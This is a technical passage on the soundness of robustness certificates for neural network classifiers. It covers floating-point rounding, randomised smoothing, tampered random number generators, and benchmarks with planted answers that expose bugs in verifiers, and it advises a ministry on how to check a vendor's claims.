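Researchers disagree on how many existing verifiers are unsound for a network's floating-point execution. Murray counts DeepZ and DeepPoly, two bound-propagation methods from ETH Zürich, among the sound ones, which is hard to reconcile with the sweeping claim by Szász and colleagues. A vendor who relies on either method should state which number formats and orders of addition the guarantee covers.

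### Networks not built to deceive

The backdoored networks show that a correct certificate can fail on the running network, but not how often this happens to networks trained in good faith. Jia and Rinard found misclassified images near the edge of a verified region, but rounding in MIPVerify may have caused some of those cases. Murray avoided this ambiguity by attacking a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. It computes in exact fractions and so makes no rounding errors, which means any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

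The certifier uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of Euclidean distance between two inputs (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). If the margin at x is greater than Lε, it cannot reach zero within distance ε of x. The method is conservative because one value of L must hold for all inputs, and Murray asked whether this slack was large enough to cover the network's rounding errors.

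The running network sometimes changed its answer within a distance that the certifier had declared robust. Murray's search for such cases started from a test image, moved towards another class until the running network changed its answer, and then looked for the furthest point that the certifier still declared robust at that distance. The search covered three networks, trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. It found 30 counterexamples for each network in each format, and all of them passed a second check in exact arithmetic.

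The certified distances in 32-bit arithmetic were far smaller than any change that would matter in a photograph, and the certified points were not test images. The distances were even smaller in 64-bit arithmetic. Counterexamples at distances large enough to matter for the task were easier to find in 16-bit arithmetic, where a single rounding error can be 8,192 times larger than in 32-bit. The 16-bit networks also have different weights from the originals, because the weights must be rounded to fit the shorter format.

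A separate search tested whether certificates for real test images fail at the usual distances, which matters more to a buyer. It started from each certified image and looked for a misclassified neighbour, using only pixel values that an 8-bit image file can store. It refuted no certificates for the 32-bit networks as trained. Murray then gave the networks very large biases that cancel in exact arithmetic, and the same search refuted 24, 204 and 370 certificates on the three datasets.

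An unsuccessful search proves nothing about the images it started from, and the results cover only three small classifiers. Still, they suggest that rounding will seldom invalidate a certificate at the usual distances if the ministry trained the network itself and runs it in 32-bit arithmetic. They do not support the same conclusion for a 16-bit network, or for weights from a vendor the ministry does not trust.

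### Subtracting the rounding error from the margin

Jia and Rinard concluded in 2020 that users had few ways to get sound results, especially on accelerated hardware. A proven allowance for rounding can cover the network's errors as well as the verifier's, and Murray worked one out for Lipschitz certificates. For every competing class, the condition is

m̂(x) − Lε − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0.

Here m̂(x) is the margin that the network computes at x, E_centre bounds its rounding error at x, and E_ball bounds the rounding error at any other input within distance ε. The proof goes from the computed margin at x to the exact margin at x, then to the exact margin at the other input, then to the computed margin there. The first and last steps each involve rounding error, so the formula includes both bounds. The proof cannot go directly from one computed margin to the other because rounding makes the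 running network's output change in small jumps, and a function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant.

To obtain the allowances, the certifier carries two numbers through the network. The number r limits the size of a layer's exact output, and D limits how far the computed output can be from the exact one. They start at r = ‖x‖ + ε and D = 0, where ‖x‖ is the length of x as a vector. For a ReLU layer with weights W, biases b and *n* inputs, the new values are

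r_new = ‖W‖r + ‖b‖

D_new = (‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖)D + κ‖|W|‖r + u‖b‖.

Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, |W| is W without its minus signs, and u is the largest relative error of one rounding. The factor κ equals (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, or roughly (n + 1)u when that product is small. The first part of D_new is the old error after the layer has stretched it, and the rest is error that the layer adds. Murray adds a term for extremely small numbers, but it is negligible in 32-bit arithmetic. The certifier also checks at each layer that no number can exceed the largest value the format can store, because the error formulas fail if one does.

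For the small network with two hidden neurons, the margin changes by at most 1 per unit of x, so L = 1. With the constant 0.6 and a radius of 0.5, subtracting Lε from the margin leaves 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The allowances are roughly a millionth in 32-bit arithmetic, so the network passes. With the constant 0.500000001, the 32-bit margin at x = 0 is 0.5, and subtracting Lε leaves nothing. The certifier therefore cannot certify the network, which is correct because the two classes tie at x = 0.5 in 32-bit arithmetic.

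The allowances hold for every order of additions. *TAO* (2025) derives the underlying bound for a sum added from left to right. Rounding in each addition multiplies the running total by 1 + δ, where δ is at most u in size, so the earliest terms are multiplied by the most such factors. In any other order, a term of an *n*-term sum still goes through at most *n* − 1 additions, so the same limit applies. Murray also checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but only for left-to-right sums, so the extension to other orders relies on the ordinary mathematical argument.

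The drawback is that some certificates are lost. The table gives certified robust accuracy, in per cent, for six networks. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset with 28 measurements per example.

| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | 32-bit network, worst-case allowance | 32-bit network, allowance based on measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
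| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

For the last column, the certifier also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic at x, measures how far the 32-bit values lie from the 64-bit ones, and adds the small worst-case error of the 64-bit run. This removes much of the pessimism in E_centre, and the 64-bit run also gives tighter limits for E_ball. The vendor can do this on a machine other than the drone's, because the measurement is used only to locate the exact margin at x, and E_ball still covers any order of additions.

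CIFAR-10 loses far more than the others because its inputs are large relative to the radius ε. The allowance for rounding grows with the norm of the input vector, while the amount needed for robustness grows with ε. The norm is about 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass. Network size does not explain the difference, since EMNIST-ByClass uses the same hidden layers and loses less than one percentage point. GPUPoly's result on the same CIFAR-10 network was far lower still, at 3.00%, even though it had a smaller set of inputs to cover.

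Murray's certifier rejected all the counterexamples from both searches, and it certified no image at the usual distances for the networks with very large biases. It takes a few seconds to a few minutes to prepare for each network, and then 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. The largest network has about 4.2 million weights.

The method so far applies to fully connected ReLU networks. It does not cover activation functions that introduce rounding error, such as tanh, fused operations, or hardware-specific code for whole layers. It certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, because the worst-case error grows too large over sums with hundreds of terms. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses much less precision. Murray identifies this as the way to extend the method to 16-bit networks.

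Rounding-error bounds can be less pessimistic if they are allowed to fail with a small probability. *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) treats rounding errors as random, with an average of zero. The errors then partly cancel, so the bound grows with the square root of the number of operations. For a chain of 3,072 roundings in 16-bit arithmetic, where the worst-case formula fails, the probabilistic formula limits the relative error to about 0.15, with a chance of at most 7.5 in a million that the true error is larger. The analysis also covers rounding errors in activation functions, using error limits such as those NVIDIA publishes for its graphics processors.

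Rounding errors are random on hardware that uses stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down by chance. Ordinary rounding is deterministic, and an attacker who chooses the weights can make the errors accumulate in the same direction. The analysis also covers only one input at a time, while a robustness certificate has to cover every input in a set. An engineer can use the resulting bounds to decide whether 16 bits are enough, but the ministry should not accept them as proof of robustness.

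### Verifying the program itself

A verifier can also represent the rounded operations directly. FMIPVerify, a tool from 2024, does this with mixed-integer linear programming. According to Murray, it represents the possible rounded results as intervals of real numbers, which the solver searches for the worst case. Its evaluation used MNIST and Fashion MNIST images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's. Even with a careful model of the network, the solver's own tolerances can produce a false result.

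Software verification analyses the code that will run. The vendor translates the ONNX file into a C program, which fixes the number format and the order of operations, and states the property as a condition that the program must never violate. A general-purpose software verifier then tries to prove that the condition always holds, modelling the program's arithmetic down to the bit. A "holds" verdict applies only to that C program, and only if the compiler keeps the order of the additions. The method suits microcontrollers better than graphics processors, which would normally run different code.

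Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on 912 problems, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answers to most problems in advance because they had either tried every possible input or built the network to have or lack the property being checked. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts on 11% of the problems and wrong ones on 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than a single layer.

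Part of the difficulty lies outside the network's code, in functions such as the exponential. These come from the C mathematical library, whose exact results differ between systems, so a verifier has to make assumptions about them. Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for these functions, but the verifiers' results hardly improved. The tools have improved since an earlier version of the benchmark appeared in 2023, but they still give wrong answers too often to be the ministry's only evidence, even for networks small enough for them to finish checking.

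### Making the order irrelevant

Szász and colleagues at the University of Szeged in Hungary have announced verifiers designed to counter their own backdoors. The two that Szász presented in February 2026, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, use an algorithm that accounts for every order in which the additions might be performed. Judging by the names, the first propagates plain intervals and the second keeps symbolic links to the input. Szász described the approach as uniquely capable of bounding the errors that the backdoors exploit. The work was still being prepared for publication, and the announcement gave no network sizes or running times, so outsiders could not yet judge how far the method scales.

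A vendor can avoid most of the problem by having the network compute with whole numbers. In *fixed-point arithmetic*, every number is a whole multiple of one step, such as 1/256, so the machine can store and add it as an integer. Integer addition is exact and gives the same total in any order, as long as the total fits. With 8-bit weights and inputs, each product is at most 16,384 in size, so a sum of 3,072 products is at most about 50 million, and a 32-bit integer can hold up to about two billion. The network still rounds when it scales a total back to 8 bits, but a designer can specify that step exactly, so a verifier can model it exactly.

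Fixed-point numbers are also easier to reason about. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) explains that each binary digit of a fixed-point sum depends only on the digits in the same position and a carry from the position before. An abstract machine can therefore check a network's calculations one position at a time. Floating-point addition first shifts the two numbers until their exponents match, so distant digits can affect one another. The paper still shows that floating-point cases can be decided using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, but only for formats with a fixed number of exponent digits.

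In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas translated the bit-level behaviour of quantized networks into a mixed-integer problem. They were targeting control systems whose processors support only integer arithmetic. On most of their benchmarks, the method solved significantly more problems than earlier approaches, which used general logic solvers to reason about individual bits. On problems that both could solve, it took about a tenth of the time.

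Integer networks also have problems. Some chips *saturate*, meaning they replace a total that is too large with the largest number they can store, so the order of operations matters again. With a limit of 127, adding 100 and 100 and then subtracting 100 gives 27, while subtracting first gives 100. Some software also scales values between layers in floating point, which brings back the original problem at those steps. Szász warns that networks often lose considerable accuracy when developers convert them to a lower precision.

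The converted network is also a new function with new weights, so the vendor has to verify it separately. *Differential verification* could in principle save some of that work, since it bounds how much the outputs of the original and converted networks can differ over a set of inputs. However, Murray notes that existing methods assume exact arithmetic in both networks.

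## Certificates that rest on random sampling

Bound propagation and branch and bound reason about a network's individual neurons, which becomes harder as the network grows. *Randomised smoothing* avoids this by treating the network as a black box and running it many times on noisy inputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) to certify classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs, when no other certified method could handle images of that size.

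### A vote over noisy copies

The method adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel value of an image, runs the network on the noisy copy, and repeats this many times. It then returns the class that the network gave most often. This whole procedure is called the *smoothed classifier*, and the certificate applies only to it. If the vendor installs the network on the drone without the noise and voting, the certificate does not apply.

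Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.5. The vendor makes 100,000 noisy copies of a picture, and the network answers "tank" on 90,000 of them. Another 100,000 copies would give a slightly different count, so the true probability p of the answer "tank" may be a little below 0.9. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical method, puts p at 0.897 or more with 99.9% confidence. The certified radius is then

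R = σΦ⁻¹(p) = 0.5 × 1.265 ≈ 0.63.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function.

The formula comes from bounding how many votes an attacker can change by moving the image a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies also moves by d but still overlaps the old cloud, which limits how much the votes can change. Cohen and colleagues proved that the classifier that loses votes fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. For that classifier, the vote share of "tank" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches one half when d = σΦ⁻¹(p). At any smaller distance, "tank" keeps its majority regardless of the network's internal structure.

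The radius is a Euclidean distance, so the ministry has to convert it before comparing it with a claim of 2/255 per pixel value. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves the image by 0.43, which is inside the certified radius. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the same change moves it by 3.04. The best ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 12% at a radius of 3, compared with 49% at 0.5.

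More noise gives larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that certified accuracy drops sharply if the network was not trained on noisy images, so a vendor usually cannot add smoothing to a finished network without retraining it.

### A guarantee with a failure rate

The theorem behind the radius is proved deductively, but it assumes that p is at least 0.897, and the only evidence for that bound is a random sample. An unlucky sample can give a false bound, so no amount of sampling can guarantee that every certificate is true, as soundness requires of a verifier. For these certificates, "sound" means that the procedure certifies a false radius with probability at most α, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.001.

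That limit applies to each image separately. If the vendor certifies 500 images with independent draws, the chance that at least one certificate is false can be as high as 39%. Setting α to 0.000002 for each image limits that chance to 0.1%, even if all the images share the same noise. In the worked case, this reduces the radius only from 0.632 to 0.628, so the ministry has little reason not to require it.

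The drone also has to sample, because nobody can compute the smoothed classifier's vote exactly. With 100 noisy copies per picture, the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds to answer and abstained on 12% of test images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can make the vote nearly even and force the drone to abstain often, without contradicting the certificate.

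A vendor's file can record the counts and the random seed, but the counts alone do not prove that the vendor drew the noise properly. The vendor might also try many seeds and submit the run with the largest radius. In the worked example, choosing the best of 1,000 runs would typically raise the radius only from 0.63 to 0.64.

Counting the votes wrongly can do more damage. Some systems discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the usual formula can then give a false radius if the vendor divides by the number of copies kept. Suppose the filter discards nine copies in ten and "tank" wins 90% of the rest. Leaving sampling error aside, the usual formula gives a radius of 0.64 with σ = 0.5. But only 9% of all copies were both kept and labelled "tank", and 1% were kept and labelled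 something else. The correct formula for two classes uses these shares:

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.09) − Φ⁻¹(0.01)) ≈ 0.25.

The true radius may be larger than 0.25, but these two shares are not enough to certify a larger one. Khilji and colleagues also tested a published filter, AuditVotes, and found label changes inside radii computed the wrong way.

### Rounding in the noise

Rounding inside the network matters less here than for a verifier, because the theorem allows any classifier and the sampling measures the network as it runs, including its rounding errors. However, the result applies only to the hardware used for the sampling, since the network may contain a backdoor triggered by its environment, like those of Szász and colleagues.

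Rounding can also affect the calculated radius. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for misclassified images just inside certified radii. They first attacked linear classifiers, for which the exact radius is the distance to a flat boundary. For one pair of MNIST digits, the attack succeeded on 23.24% of test images when they measured distances in ordinary floating point. When they used a proven upper limit on each distance instead, it succeeded on at most 0.16% of test images for any pair. They also attacked a conventional neural network that a MILP solver had analysed. The solver had wrongly certified 1,531 of the 9,671 images for which they found an adversarial example, again with distances in ordinary floating point.

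Jin and colleagues' results for randomised smoothing are less convincing. They attacked a smoothed classifier that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and reported success on 21.11% of certified images with 100 draws per vote and very strong noise, and on 4.79% with 10,000 draws. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the attack (*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, 2022). They objected that it counted a bare majority for the wrong class as a success, and that anyone who tries enough candidate images will get such a majority by luck. The drop in success with more draws fits this explanation, because extra draws reduce sampling error but not rounding error. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the failure probability that smoothing allows.

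They proposed computing the radius with outward rounding, which stopped their attack on randomly generated linear classifiers. The calculation of the radius from the vote count is short, so a careful programmer can control its errors. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), for example, finds the radius of a more complicated smoothing method by repeatedly halving an interval, with an explicit limit on the numerical error.

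Voráček and Hein found a more serious problem in the noise itself. They built a classifier that takes one number x, subtracts a = 210/255, adds a back, and outputs 1 if the result equals x and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the output is always 1, but in floating point, rounding makes some values of x fail the test. A noisy copy of a almost always passes, because the computer produced it by adding something to a. Only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 pass, so the majority vote at 0 is different. With 100,000 draws and σ = 0.5, smoothing still certifies a radius of at least 1.26 around a, even though 0 is only 0.82 away.

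The theorem fails because the computer rounds the noise before adding it to the image. The values that a noisy copy can take then depend on the original image, so a network can identify the original from the copy. If the computer rounded only the exact sum of image and noise, the rounding would count as part of the network and the theorem would still hold.

The same trick works on images. Voráček and Hein constructed a classifier with a certified radius of 3 around each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest vendor who knew the test images could combine this classifier with a normal network. The product would then have false certificates on the test set and behave normally elsewhere. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected the emissions test.

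Their repair draws whole-number noise directly, as follows:

1. Using exact arithmetic, the program computes how often Gaussian noise would round to each whole brightness level, and stores the results as a table of thresholds.
2. For each pixel value, it draws a random 64-bit integer and looks up the corresponding noise level in the table.
3. It adds this level to the pixel value, which is also a whole number, so no rounding occurs. It cuts off extreme values and passes the result to the network.

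With this method, smoothing correctly certifies a radius of only 0.6 in the example with 0 and 210/255. For ordinary networks, the repair barely lowers certified accuracy. On 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 60.0%, compared with 60.2% for the standard method. The time per image rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds when all the images shared the same noise, and to 31.70 seconds with fresh noise for each. The drone has to round its noisy images in the same way, because the certificate covers the network together with the rounding. Inputs that are not whole numbers, such as some sensor readings, need further adjustments.

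### The source of the random numbers

Voráček and Hein's repair assumes access to a fair coin. Computers normally use a *pseudo-random number generator*, a program that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting number, the seed. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, showed that an attacker who alters this program can change the certified radius without changing the network. In one of their scenarios, a military analyst uses smoothing to decide how far to trust the detection of an enemy tank in a satellite image. The attacker can inflate the radius so that the analyst trusts a false detection, or shrink it so that the analyst ignores a real tank.

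Researchers modified NumPy's default random number generator and certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 draws each. Their most effective change made all the noise positive. It increased the computed radius by at least half for 28% of the images they compared, and for one image the radius was 81 times too large. Errors of this size help an attacker. Cohen and colleagues attacked certified ImageNet images and found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the correct radius for 17% of them, and within twice the radius for 53%.

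Standard tests can miss such changes. The US standards agency NIST publishes 15 tests for random number generators, and three of them detected every altered generator on sequences of a million bits. But for the two mildest changes, the pass rates dropped noticeably only on sequences longer than 100,000 bits, although NIST's recommended minimum for these tests is 100 bits. One altered generator also passed a common test of whether 5,000 numbers follow a Gaussian distribution.

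Voráček and Hein suggest a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. Dahiya and colleagues warn that this is not enough, because an attacker can also tamper with the code that turns uniform random numbers into Gaussian noise, and they count that code as part of the trusted base. The table of thresholds helps here because the ministry can compute it independently and compare the results. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) also treats randomness as an attack vector in machine learning.

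### Repeating the sampling

The ministry can repeat the sampling with its own random generator and certification code, so it does not have to inspect the vendor's. It needs the network in a form that it can run, the value of σ, and the rules for rounding or discarding noisy copies. The program that draws the noise, counts the votes and computes the radius is short, so the ministry can write its own. In the worked case, two properly conducted runs of 100,000 draws would rarely differ by more than about 400 votes, so a larger gap would need an explanation. The ministry can also use its own radius instead of the vendor's.

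Some precautions are necessary:

- The ministry should choose its seed after the vendor has delivered the network, and include test images that the vendor has never seen.
- It should run the network on its own hardware, preferably the drone's. Dahiya and colleagues point out that a dishonest cloud service could remove the user's noise and substitute its own.
- It should make sure that the network keeps no memory between runs. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another class afterwards, which would produce false certificates.

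Repeating the full procedure takes the ministry about as much computing time as it took the vendor. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card. At that rate, 500 images take about 2 hours for CIFAR-10 and 15 hours for ImageNet. For all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1,500 GPU-hours. It proposes training a second network to predict the votes, but a ministry that receives radii computed this way should still do its own sampling.

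Confirming a stated radius takes fewer random draws than finding the largest one. If the vendor claims only 0.5 in the worked case, the ministry has to show that p exceeds Φ(1), or 0.841. If the true vote share is 0.9, a thousand draws would nearly always be enough. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes methods that let the tester stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient, without weakening the guarantee.

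The checker of a deductive proof can follow the steps that the verifier found without repeating the search, and an unlucky draw cannot make an accepted proof wrong. But the proof for a large network can be impractically long, whereas the time needed for sampling depends only on the number of draws and the time per run. The ministry should therefore prefer a proof for a small network, which also means the drone doesn't have to run the network a hundred times for every picture. If the network is too large for any verifier, repeated sampling may be the only check available.

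## Programming errors in verifiers and tests with known answers

A programming error can also make a verifier report that a property holds when it does not. Exact arithmetic would not prevent this, because the error is unrelated to rounding. Developers usually prove that their method is sound, but *DelBugV* (2023) points out that bugs in the implementation can still produce wrong results.

### Why false proofs go unnoticed

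Programmers find most bugs because a program crashes or someone recognises a wrong answer. On a hard verification problem nobody knows the right answer, so when a verifier wrongly reports that a property holds, the result looks like a success.

For the 2023 competition, the α,β-CROWN team contributed 200 problems on vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The team had removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample. Marabou returned "holds" on every problem, and no competitor could produce a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues report that the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

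The competition still uses these problems, although the α,β-CROWN team now warns that they may not reveal unsoundness. According to Ladner and colleagues, ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, answered "holds" on all 200 in 2026, while the next best verifier did so on 123. Nobody can tell from the scores whether ACT is much better than its rivals or has a bug.

External solvers were a known weak point years before 2023. Reluplex, Marabou's 2017 predecessor, relied on floating-point linear programming. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) warned that many verification tools did not guarantee soundness, because a floating-point solver may report that a solvable set of constraints has no solution. If those constraints describe a counterexample, the verifier then wrongly reports that none exists.

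When two verifiers disagree, running the reported counterexample through the network shows which one is wrong. *DelBugV* starts from such a case and shrinks the network while the error persists, which gives developers a smaller example to debug. It can be used only after someone has found a problem on which a verifier errs.

### Planting counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues released SoundnessBench in December 2024 to supply problems with known answers. They train networks to misclassify one chosen point near a given input, so a verifier that reports "holds" for that input is wrong. But if the verifier's initial attack finds the planted point, its bounding code is not tested. The network therefore has to misclassify the planted point while classifying almost all the points around it correctly.

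For each network, they proceed as follows:

1. They draw 20 random inputs with random labels from two classes. The inputs have 10, 25 or 75 coordinates, and the radius is 0.2 or 0.5.
2. For ten of the inputs, they choose a random point near a corner of the allowed box. Every coordinate differs from the original by between 98% and 100% of the radius.
3. They train the network with two penalties. One applies until the wrong class leads by 0.01 at the planted point. The other comes from adversarial training, in which an attack searches for misclassified points and the network learns to classify them correctly.
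4. They attack the finished network much harder, with 1,000 starts of 5,000 steps each and a standard collection of other attacks. They discard every planted point that no longer works or that lies in a box where an attack succeeds.

The lead in step 3 is kept small because attacks find a confident mistake more easily. When Zhou and colleagues used an ordinary training penalty without this limit, at most 1.2 of the ten planted points stayed hidden on average, compared with 5.8 to 10 with the limit. Training on only the latest attack also failed because it undid what the network had learned from earlier ones, which they fixed by keeping the points from the last 300 rounds.

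The benchmark has 26 networks of nine designs, with 206 planted counterexamples. Another 260 cases have no planted counterexample, so a developer cannot assume that every property is violated. The misclassified regions are tiny. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the nearest correctly classified point was on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 away from the planted counterexample, while the perturbation radii were 0.5 and 0.2.

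### The bugs that SoundnessBench exposed

Zhou and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou 100 seconds per case. Three of the tools gave false "holds" verdicts.

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from the same mistake in handling average pooling. A pooling layer slides a window across an image and outputs the average of the values inside it. For the values 1, 2, 6 and 3 and a window two values wide, a step of one gives 1.5, 4 and 4.5, while a step of two gives only 1.5 and 4.5. Both verifiers compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which handled pooling as if the step always equaled the window's width. When the step was different, the library returned unsound bounds without a warning.

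Two of the pooling networks that triggered the bug together contained ten hidden counterexamples. When the verifiers split on neurons, both reported "holds" on all ten. When they split on inputs, α,β-CROWN was wrong on seven and NeuralSAT on four. The library's developers used these cases to fix the bug, and both verifiers have adopted the fix. Checking one verifier's result with the other would have given the same false answer, so agreement between tools is weak evidence unless they use different code.

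The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly returned "holds" on 29 of 30 planted cases in one network with tanh activations and two vision transformers. Its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi's engine for quadratic problems, but the specific cause is unknown. The 2024 version made no such mistake on the tanh network and does not support the transformers, so nobody has shown that the transformer bug is gone. On the 20 transformer cases without planted points, the 2023 version also returned "holds" every time, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none, so Marabou would have looked like the best verifier by far without the planted cases.

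PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false "holds" on any network. This is weak evidence that they handle average pooling correctly, because neither proved anything about the pooling networks, even in the cases without planted points, and a verifier that runs out of time cannot give a false "holds".

Zhou and colleagues also measured how large a bug has to be before SoundnessBench reveals it. They deliberately added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran them on four convolutional networks. In one experiment, they shrank the radius and the intermediate bounds by a fixed fraction, and the first false "holds" appeared at 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the verifier. In the other, they made branch and bound discard a random share of its new pieces. The first false "holds" appeared at 38% to 45%, so a verifier that discarded a third of the pieces would have passed on all four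 networks.

Time limits probably explain this. Splitting a piece in two and then losing a third of the resulting pieces leaves 1.33 on average. If the verifier can prove few of them, the list keeps growing and time runs out before it can declare success. On an easier network, the same bug could quickly produce a false "holds".

### Boolean formulas as networks

The known answers in the SAT ReLU benchmark, by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, come from Boolean logic. Each problem starts from a random Boolean formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The formula is *satisfiable* if some way of setting each variable to true or false makes every clause true. The benchmark has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, each with 2 to 100 variables.

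Manino turns each formula into a network with one hidden layer, adapting a construction from the original work on Reluplex. The network has one input per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. A single ReLU can test the clause above:

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

This term equals 1 if x₁ and x₃ are false and x₂ is true, the only assignment that breaks the clause, and 0 otherwise. If the first output is 1 minus the sum of these terms, it reaches 1 only when all the clauses are true.

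The inputs may also take values between 0 and 1, which could make an unsatisfiable formula appear satisfiable. With every input at 0.5, the clause above gives ReLU(−0.5) = 0 and appears to be satisfied, as does any other clause of three different variables. The second output prevents this. It can be the sum over all variables of x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so one exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

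A verifier is wrong if it answers "holds" for a satisfiable formula or "violated" for an unsatisfiable one. The counterexamples are isolated points that meet both conditions with no margin, so a slight rounding error may exclude them. A wrong verdict could therefore come from either rounding or a programming mistake.

A correct "violated" answer may also come from the verifier's initial attack rather than its bounding code. Four verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, answered all 100 problems correctly in the 2026 competition, but their scores do not show how often the bounding code was tested.

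### Networks that are robust by construction

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, approached the problem from the other side and built networks for which "holds" is the right answer. One of their constructions uses pairs of neurons that cannot both be inactive. For an input x between −1 and 1, take

ReLU(0.1 + x) and ReLU(0.1 − x).

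The two expressions in brackets always add up to 0.2, so the larger is at least 0.1. If the correct class scores the larger value and every other class scores 0, the network is robust. A verifier that treats the neurons separately has to allow for both being zero, so it cannot prove robustness without splitting. In another construction, the first layers map every allowed input to the same point. The rest of the network can then be as large as the tester likes without affecting robustness.

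Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 cases with known answers. α,β-CROWN proved 193 and PyRAT proved 160, and neither gave a false "violated" result. Marabou gave five false "violated" results, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. They attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. Some appeared when they set the radius to 99.9% of the distance at which the network first changes its answer.

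The 225 labels are not equally certain. For 31 cases, a MILP solver computed that distance. For another 22, in which the network is a polynomial, a numerical search from 50 random starting points found no place where the class changes, which is the kind of evidence that known answers are supposed to replace. The other 172 labels rest on mathematical arguments like the one about the pairs.

Testing a verifier on provably robust cases cannot reveal a false "holds", because "holds" is the correct answer for all of them. A program that always printed "holds" would score 225 out of 225. Troxell and colleagues found their most serious bug with a separate set of cases, in which they made the radius slightly too large so that a counterexample existed.

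To prove that a network with ten classes is robust, a verifier has to show that none of the nine other classes can score higher than the correct one. One open-source verifier had a bug in a preliminary check, which used a MILP solver to test the classes in turn but returned only the last result. If a network could mistake a tank for a truck but not for a tree, and "tree" came last, the verifier would return "holds". Its developers have accepted a fix. The paper does not name the verifier because of anonymous peer review, so the ministry cannot tell from it whether a vendor used an affected version.

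SoundnessBench could not have exposed this bug, since its networks have only two classes and the verifier never has to combine several answers.

### Checking bounds and rules directly

A tester can also look for errors in the bounds. When a network runs on an allowed input, every neuron's value must lie between the bounds the verifier computed for it. ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the values with its bounds. In the small network with two hidden neurons, the input x = 0.9 gives b = 0.8. If a bug had set the upper bound for b to 0.7, this one run would reveal it.

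The check needs no known answer and works even when the verdict is "unknown", so the ministry could apply it to the vendor's own network if the verifier makes its bounds available. It would probably have caught the pooling mistake, which made the bounds for a layer wrong. It would have missed the mistake with several classes, where the verifier combined correct results wrongly, and it would also miss a skipped piece in branch and bound. Loose bounds hide errors too, since a miscalculated bound can still lie beyond any value the neuron takes. ACT itself received ten penalties in the 2026 competition.

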